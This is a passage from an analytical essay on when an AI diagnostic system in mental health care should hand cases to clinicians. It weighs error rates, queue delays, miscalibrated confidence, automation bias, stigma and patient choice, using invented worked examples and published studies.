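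Published versions of the rule are usually incomplete. The standard version compares the expert's chance of being right with the system's and leaves out delay. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out this version before extending it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the queue but assumes that the experts are always right. In its version, the system hands over a question when the expected cost of the system's own error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which covers the expert's time and the extra wait for cases queued behind it.

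The threshold should therefore change as the queue does. Suppose a wrong answer does 1 unit of harm. If one more handover does 0.1 units, the system should hand over any case where its answer is less than 90% likely to be right. If the queue grows and the harm from one more handover rises to 0.3, the system should hand over only cases below 70%. A service that kept its threshold at 90% would keep adding to a queue that was already harming people. The value of *d* for Ruth should also include the harm to patients who wait longer because she joined the queue.

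### A thousand patients

Suppose a system assesses 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a history on the service's list. It misdiagnoses 18% of those 200 and 10% of the other 800, for a total of 36 + 80 = 116 errors. Under the fixed rule, clinicians would assess the 200 instead. The table assumes that waiting harms 5% of them and counts each harm as one error. All the numbers are invented.

| Who assesses the 200 | Error rate for the 200 | Wrong diagnoses among all 1,000 | Patients harmed by waiting | Total |
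|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 18% | 116 | 0 | 116 |
| Clinicians | 12% | 104 | 10 | 114 |
| Clinicians who are misled more often | 22% | 124 | 10 | 134 |

If clinicians are wrong 12% of the time, the rule prevents 12 wrong diagnoses, but the delay reduces the gain to 2. Counting the delay, the rule helps only if clinicians are wrong less than 13% of the time. If they are wrong 22% of the time, the rule adds 8 wrong diagnoses even without counting the delay.

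The system is nearly twice as likely to be wrong about patients with a listed history. This supports handing them over to clinicians, but the decision also depends on how often clinicians are wrong about them.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis does twice as much harm to these 200 patients. The net gain with the better clinicians rises from 2 to 14, and the net loss with the worse ones rises from 18 to 26. If these patients have more to lose, the choice matters more, but someone arguing for clinicians still has to show that they would do better.

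### Why confidence can mislead

To estimate *s*, a service needs past cases with reliable diagnoses, including enough patients similar to the current one. Psychiatry rarely has either, so services may be tempted to use the system's confidence instead.

A system's confidence ratings can be accurate on average but far too high for a small group. Suppose a system diagnoses 500 patients and rates each diagnosis as 90% likely to be correct. It is right about 437 of the 475 patients with common problems, but only 13 of the 25 with an uncommon combination, such as OCD and a recent assault. Overall, it is right about 450 of the 500, which matches its ratings. If it referred patients to a clinician only when its confidence fell below 80%, it would refer none of the 25.

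This happens because a model learns mostly from the kinds of patients who appear most often in its training data. If a recent assault, avoidance and poor sleep nearly always came with a PTSD label in that data, the model will assign PTSD a high probability for someone like Ruth, who resembles a typical case.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a similar pattern in general medicine. They tested models that used health records and chest X-rays to detect 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One model's stated probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average, but by 49 points among patients who had the condition. For many conditions, setting aside the least certain cases left performance about the same or made it worse.

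The 49-point gap overstates the problem. If a condition affects 5 patients in 100 and the model can't tell which ones, it should give everyone a probability of 5%. It will then be 95 points off for the five who are ill, even though its probabilities are correct. But a threshold rule would still never send those five to a clinician, because a 5% probability of illness counts as high confidence that the patient is well. Giving rare conditions more weight in training narrowed the gap but didn't reliably improve the handovers.

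Using a threshold to withhold uncertain answers can also make a service less fair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that this usually raises average accuracy but can widen the gap between groups. Withholding answers worked better when the model was already equally accurate for every group, but that is when patients with unusual histories need the protection least.

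Deferring cases below a confidence threshold sometimes makes a model more accurate on the rest. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model that classified images of the digestive tract was 68% accurate on all cases and 85% accurate on the quarter where its confidence was highest. However, experts would have had to read the other three quarters, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in the quarter it kept.

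Researchers have only partly tested the idea in mental health. Riad, Denais and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, recorded 865 French adults describing how they felt and how they had been sleeping. They trained a model to detect signs of depression and other problems, and tested its performance when it could withhold uncertain answers. The model was fairly consistent between men and women but much less so between age groups. No clinician took over the withheld cases, and the participants had no known severe psychiatric disorder.

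Asking a language model to flag when it has too little information is no more reliable. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), two psychiatrists judged whether each of 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital contained enough information for a diagnosis. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then assessed the same notes with instructions to withhold a diagnosis if the evidence was insufficient. Most of the models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists thought couldn't be diagnosed. Mistral, one of the more cautious models, made fewer of these mistakes but withheld a diagnosis in nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the rate of mistaken diagnoses is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

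Estimating *s* is also hard because, as Saketos and colleagues point out, a service finds out whether the system was right only in the cases it hands over. If the service starts with too high an estimate for some group, it will hand over few of those patients and never get the evidence to correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by starting with a pessimistic estimate for any kind of answer that experts have rarely checked, then making it less pessimistic as checks accumulate.

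This is a reasonable argument for a temporary fixed rule. A service could hand over every patient with a listed history to a clinician for the first few months, find out how often the system and the clinicians were wrong, and then decide whether to continue. But the algorithm treats an expert's answer as the truth, so a psychiatric service would need more than one clinician's opinion on at least some cases.

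### How often will the clinician be wrong?

The rate at which clinicians disagree gives a lower limit for *c*. The two psychiatrists in Presacan and colleagues' project chose the same specific diagnosis in 79.9% of the cases that both thought contained enough information. If each case has one correct diagnosis, at least one of them was wrong in the other 20.1%, so their average error rate was at least 10%, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake. The 12% in the thousand-patient example therefore looks optimistic. For patients like Ruth, *c* could be far higher, given how often clinicians in Wislocki's experiment chose PTSD for a patient who had OCD.

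The error rate also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy women in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a model that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when the expert is doing badly. It beat the standard method in three tasks, including reading chest X-rays, but the experts were simulated. The method also requires fairly prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, which is rarely possible with a psychiatric diagnosis.

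Handing over a case can itself change how well the clinician does. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 hospital clinicians treated invented patients, based on real ones, who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. The clinicians first worked alone. Then some saw all of an AI model's predictions, while others saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were mostly wrong. The results for the affected conditions were as follows:

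| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions seems to have helped a little, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before were barely affected, but they differed from the others in several ways, so experience may not be the reason. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from this experiment that deferral moves errors instead of removing them.

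If Ruth's report rated PTSD as likely and left OCD to the clinician, her practitioner might take the missing rating as evidence against OCD. Handing over the whole case without suggestions would avoid this contrast between rated and unrated diagnoses. Either way, a service should measure *c* among cases it has handed over, since clinicians may do worse on them than they do when working without the AI.

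### Tests of learning to defer

For years, researchers tested learning to defer mostly with simulated clinicians, and early results were promising. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of uncertainty to the method. For one lung condition, their version reached the same score as the older one while handing over 36% of patients to clinicians instead of 69%.

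In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) ran what they describe as the first test on medical images with real clinicians' readings. Up to ten radiologists had read each of 324 chest X-rays, with and without help from an AI tool. The standard method, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the AI alone and 91.9% for radiologists alone.

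A version with a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's answer, reached 97.5% while handing over 38% of cases. This is a large gain, but the selection model did just as well when it was given only the condition in question and no information about the patient. It had in effect learned a fixed rule for each condition, such as letting the AI look for a fracture. Rules like this are useful, and a psychiatric service could try them with far less data than a rule for individual patients would need. The result doesn't show, though, that a model can identify the particular patients a clinician would do better with.

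Sun and colleagues also had to combine the radiologists' readings into one average reader, because different radiologists had read different images. They got similar results on two larger datasets, where they simulated the AI and the AI-assisted radiologists.

The choice of cases can also make the human less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first showed that several deferral methods hand over a disproportionate share of uncommon kinds of case. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over a tenth of all cases, they included 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

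The researchers then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When half the galaxies were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they got only 62% right. The same thing happened in reverse with non-smooth galaxies. People apparently expected a mixture, and after a long run of identical answers they began to doubt themselves and switch.

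Diagnosing patients is very different from sorting galaxies, so clinicians might react differently. But a fixed rule based on history would also produce a one-sided queue. If most of the patients in it really had PTSD, a reviewer might start to reject correct PTSD labels. A service therefore can't assume that its clinicians will be as accurate on the selected cases as on a normal mixture.

There is better evidence for using a score to decide how much review a case gets. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier. An AI system scored mammograms from 1 to 10. A radiologist read every mammogram, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first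 Lancet study shows*. Among 105,934 women, the rate of cancers found between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with the usual two readers, HealthDay (2026) reports. The trial established that the AI arrangement was no worse than the usual one, but not that it was better.

A psychiatric trial could borrow this design. Every patient would see a clinician, and the selection rule would decide who got a longer interview or a second opinion. The trial would need to compare a fixed rule, a threshold and a learned rule, and follow patients long enough to see which diagnoses held up. Until then, a service that sets a threshold is partly guessing. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) advises choosing the threshold before the system is used, rechecking it as the mix of patients changes and deciding in advance what happens to the cases below it.

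### Is it fair to select patients by their history?

The main argument for using history to decide which cases go to a clinician is that a mistake can do these patients more harm. A wrong diagnosis can stay in the record for years, and a patient who has already been misdiagnosed knows how hard it is to remove. It seems reasonable to give these patients a clinician's review that other patients don't get.

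These patients may also deserve a chance to be heard. If clinicians once dismissed what Ruth told them, talking with someone who takes her account seriously could be worthwhile even if the diagnosis stays the same. This argument doesn't support a file review, because a reviewer who reads Ruth's file and clicks "approve" hasn't heard her. She also may not want to describe the assault to yet another person.

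The first objection to deferring on history alone is that it slows care. Of two people with the same symptoms and the same label, one would wait five days longer because a man once attacked her. Treating her differently is defensible if it helps her, but if clinicians are wrong about patients like her 22% of the time, a policy meant to protect her makes her worse off.

*Imagining a Safe Space* reports that people who come to Australian emergency departments for mental health reasons wait longer and stay longer than other patients. In *Experiences providing care to patients with mental health conditions*, staff at a hospital in Jerusalem said that colleagues left such patients waiting at triage and sometimes overlooked a serious physical illness. A rule that sent these patients to a separate queue could easily give staff another reason to see them last.

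The second objection is stigma, because staff can come to read a mark that means "check this case carefully" as "difficult patient". The nearest evidence concerns the flags that some American hospitals put in records to warn staff about patients' past behavior. More than half of the emergency nurses in *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* said that a flag made them approach the patient with caution, and some admitted treating flagged patients differently in a way they saw as negative. They said the quality of care didn't suffer, though they may not be well placed to judge their own care.

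Such flags are also unevenly distributed by race. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* examined the records of 195,601 emergency patients, of whom 683 had a flag. About 71% of the flagged patients were Black, compared with 58% of patients without flags. These figures can't show how much of the difference was due to staff bias, and a flag for violence is more damning than a note about trauma. But a rule based on recorded history will reproduce any bias in how that history was recorded.

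It may be possible to choose which patients to refer to a clinician without labelling them. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical images that uses patients' sex, age group or race during training but doesn't require this information when deciding whether to involve a clinician. Earlier methods for making deferral fair generally did. A psychiatric version could avoid putting a new label on Ruth, but it might work by inferring from her other answers that someone had abused her, which many people would find more disturbing than being asked.

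A simpler protection is to add other patients to the review queue at random, so that being in it reveals nothing about a person's past. The random cases would also show how often the system is wrong about patients it doesn't select and make the queue less one-sided. But they would take up reviewers' time and lengthen waits.

The third objection is that patients might hide abuse. If people learn that mentioning it means a longer wait or a stranger reading about it, some will leave it out. There seems to be no study of whether this happens with diagnostic software, but even a few cases could matter. In the thousand-patient example, the fixed rule with the better clinicians led to a net reduction of 2 errors. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients conceal their history and stay with the system, and it misdiagnoses about 30% of them because it lacks an important fact. The total rises to 116.6 errors,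 slightly worse than having no rule. Those 20 people would also lose the chance to get help with what happened to them.

### Letting patients choose

Patients could decide whether they want a review. Utah's prescribing pilots already let them ask for a clinician. A diagnostic service could show Ruth its suggestion in plain words, estimate the wait for a clinician, and ask whether she would like one to look at the suggestion first. If it offered everyone the same choice, nobody would have to disclose abuse to get a review.

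Ruth could easily use this choice because she knows she was checking the stove long before the assault. She might object as soon as she read that her checking was a reaction to it. But someone less sure of herself might accept the label because it came from a clinic. People who have learned that complaining doesn't help may be the least likely to ask, so a service that relied on requests alone would miss some of the patients it was most meant to protect.

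Declining a review is harder to allow. Ruth might reasonably prefer to start treatment this week, or to keep the details of the assault from another reader. A competent adult can usually make that choice about her own care, but to make it well she needs to know how often the system is wrong about patients like her, and the service may not know. A refusal also shouldn't cancel an alert about immediate danger. In Illinois, a patient presumably couldn't waive the therapist's duty to approve an AI treatment plan.

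Whether clinician review is the default matters because many patients will keep whatever default they are given. An anxious patient who ignores the question will wait for a clinician if review is automatic, but will get a diagnosis that no clinician has checked if review happens only on request. Review should be the default where clinicians clearly do better than the AI, and offered as an option where the difference is small or unknown.

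### When the patient's account conflicts with the label

A service can also base the choice on what the patient said. If Ruth told the chatbot that she had been checking the stove since she was nineteen, and the system attributed her checking to last year's assault, the dates would conflict. That conflict is a much better reason for a handover than the assault itself, because it points to a possible mistake and gives the clinician a specific question to ask. It can also prompt a handover even when the system's confidence is high.

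The check could help a lot if it works. Suppose 50 of the 200 patients with a listed history gave an account that conflicts with the system's output, and that 20 of the system's 36 errors were among these 50. If clinicians are wrong 12% of the time, handing over only these 50 leaves 102 wrong diagnoses among the 1,000 patients. Waiting harms two or three people, which brings the total to about 104 or 105, compared with 114 when all 200 are handed over. Clinicians would probably be wrong more often about such confusing cases, but the handover would still help as long as their error rate stayed below 35%.

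In general medicine, *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested a related idea by adding a step that checked the system's outputs and flagged doubtful ones for review. The check flagged 27.7% of outputs. Accuracy among the rest was 84.4%, compared with 71.5% across all outputs. The check caught 861 of roughly 1,425 wrong outputs and missed 564. No clinician reviewed the flagged cases, so the test shows how well the check found errors but not how many a clinician would have corrected.

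Such a check can find a conflict only if the patient has given the relevant fact. If nobody asked Ruth when her checking began, her account will be consistent with the PTSD label. Presacan and colleagues' results suggest that a language model won't reliably detect the gap. Unless the researchers told it to request more information, GPT-5.4 did so in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists thought the first part of a note was insufficient. A fixed list of questions about dates would be safer, and Ruth's answers might make the handover unnecessary.

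Patients can also describe their lives in a way that hides the conflict. Ruth might write that everything went wrong after the attack, because it feels that way to her, and leave out the years of hand-washing because she is ashamed of them. Her history is useful here. When a patient mentions an assault, the software can ask when each symptom began and offer a review, without moving her to the back of a queue because she answered honestly.
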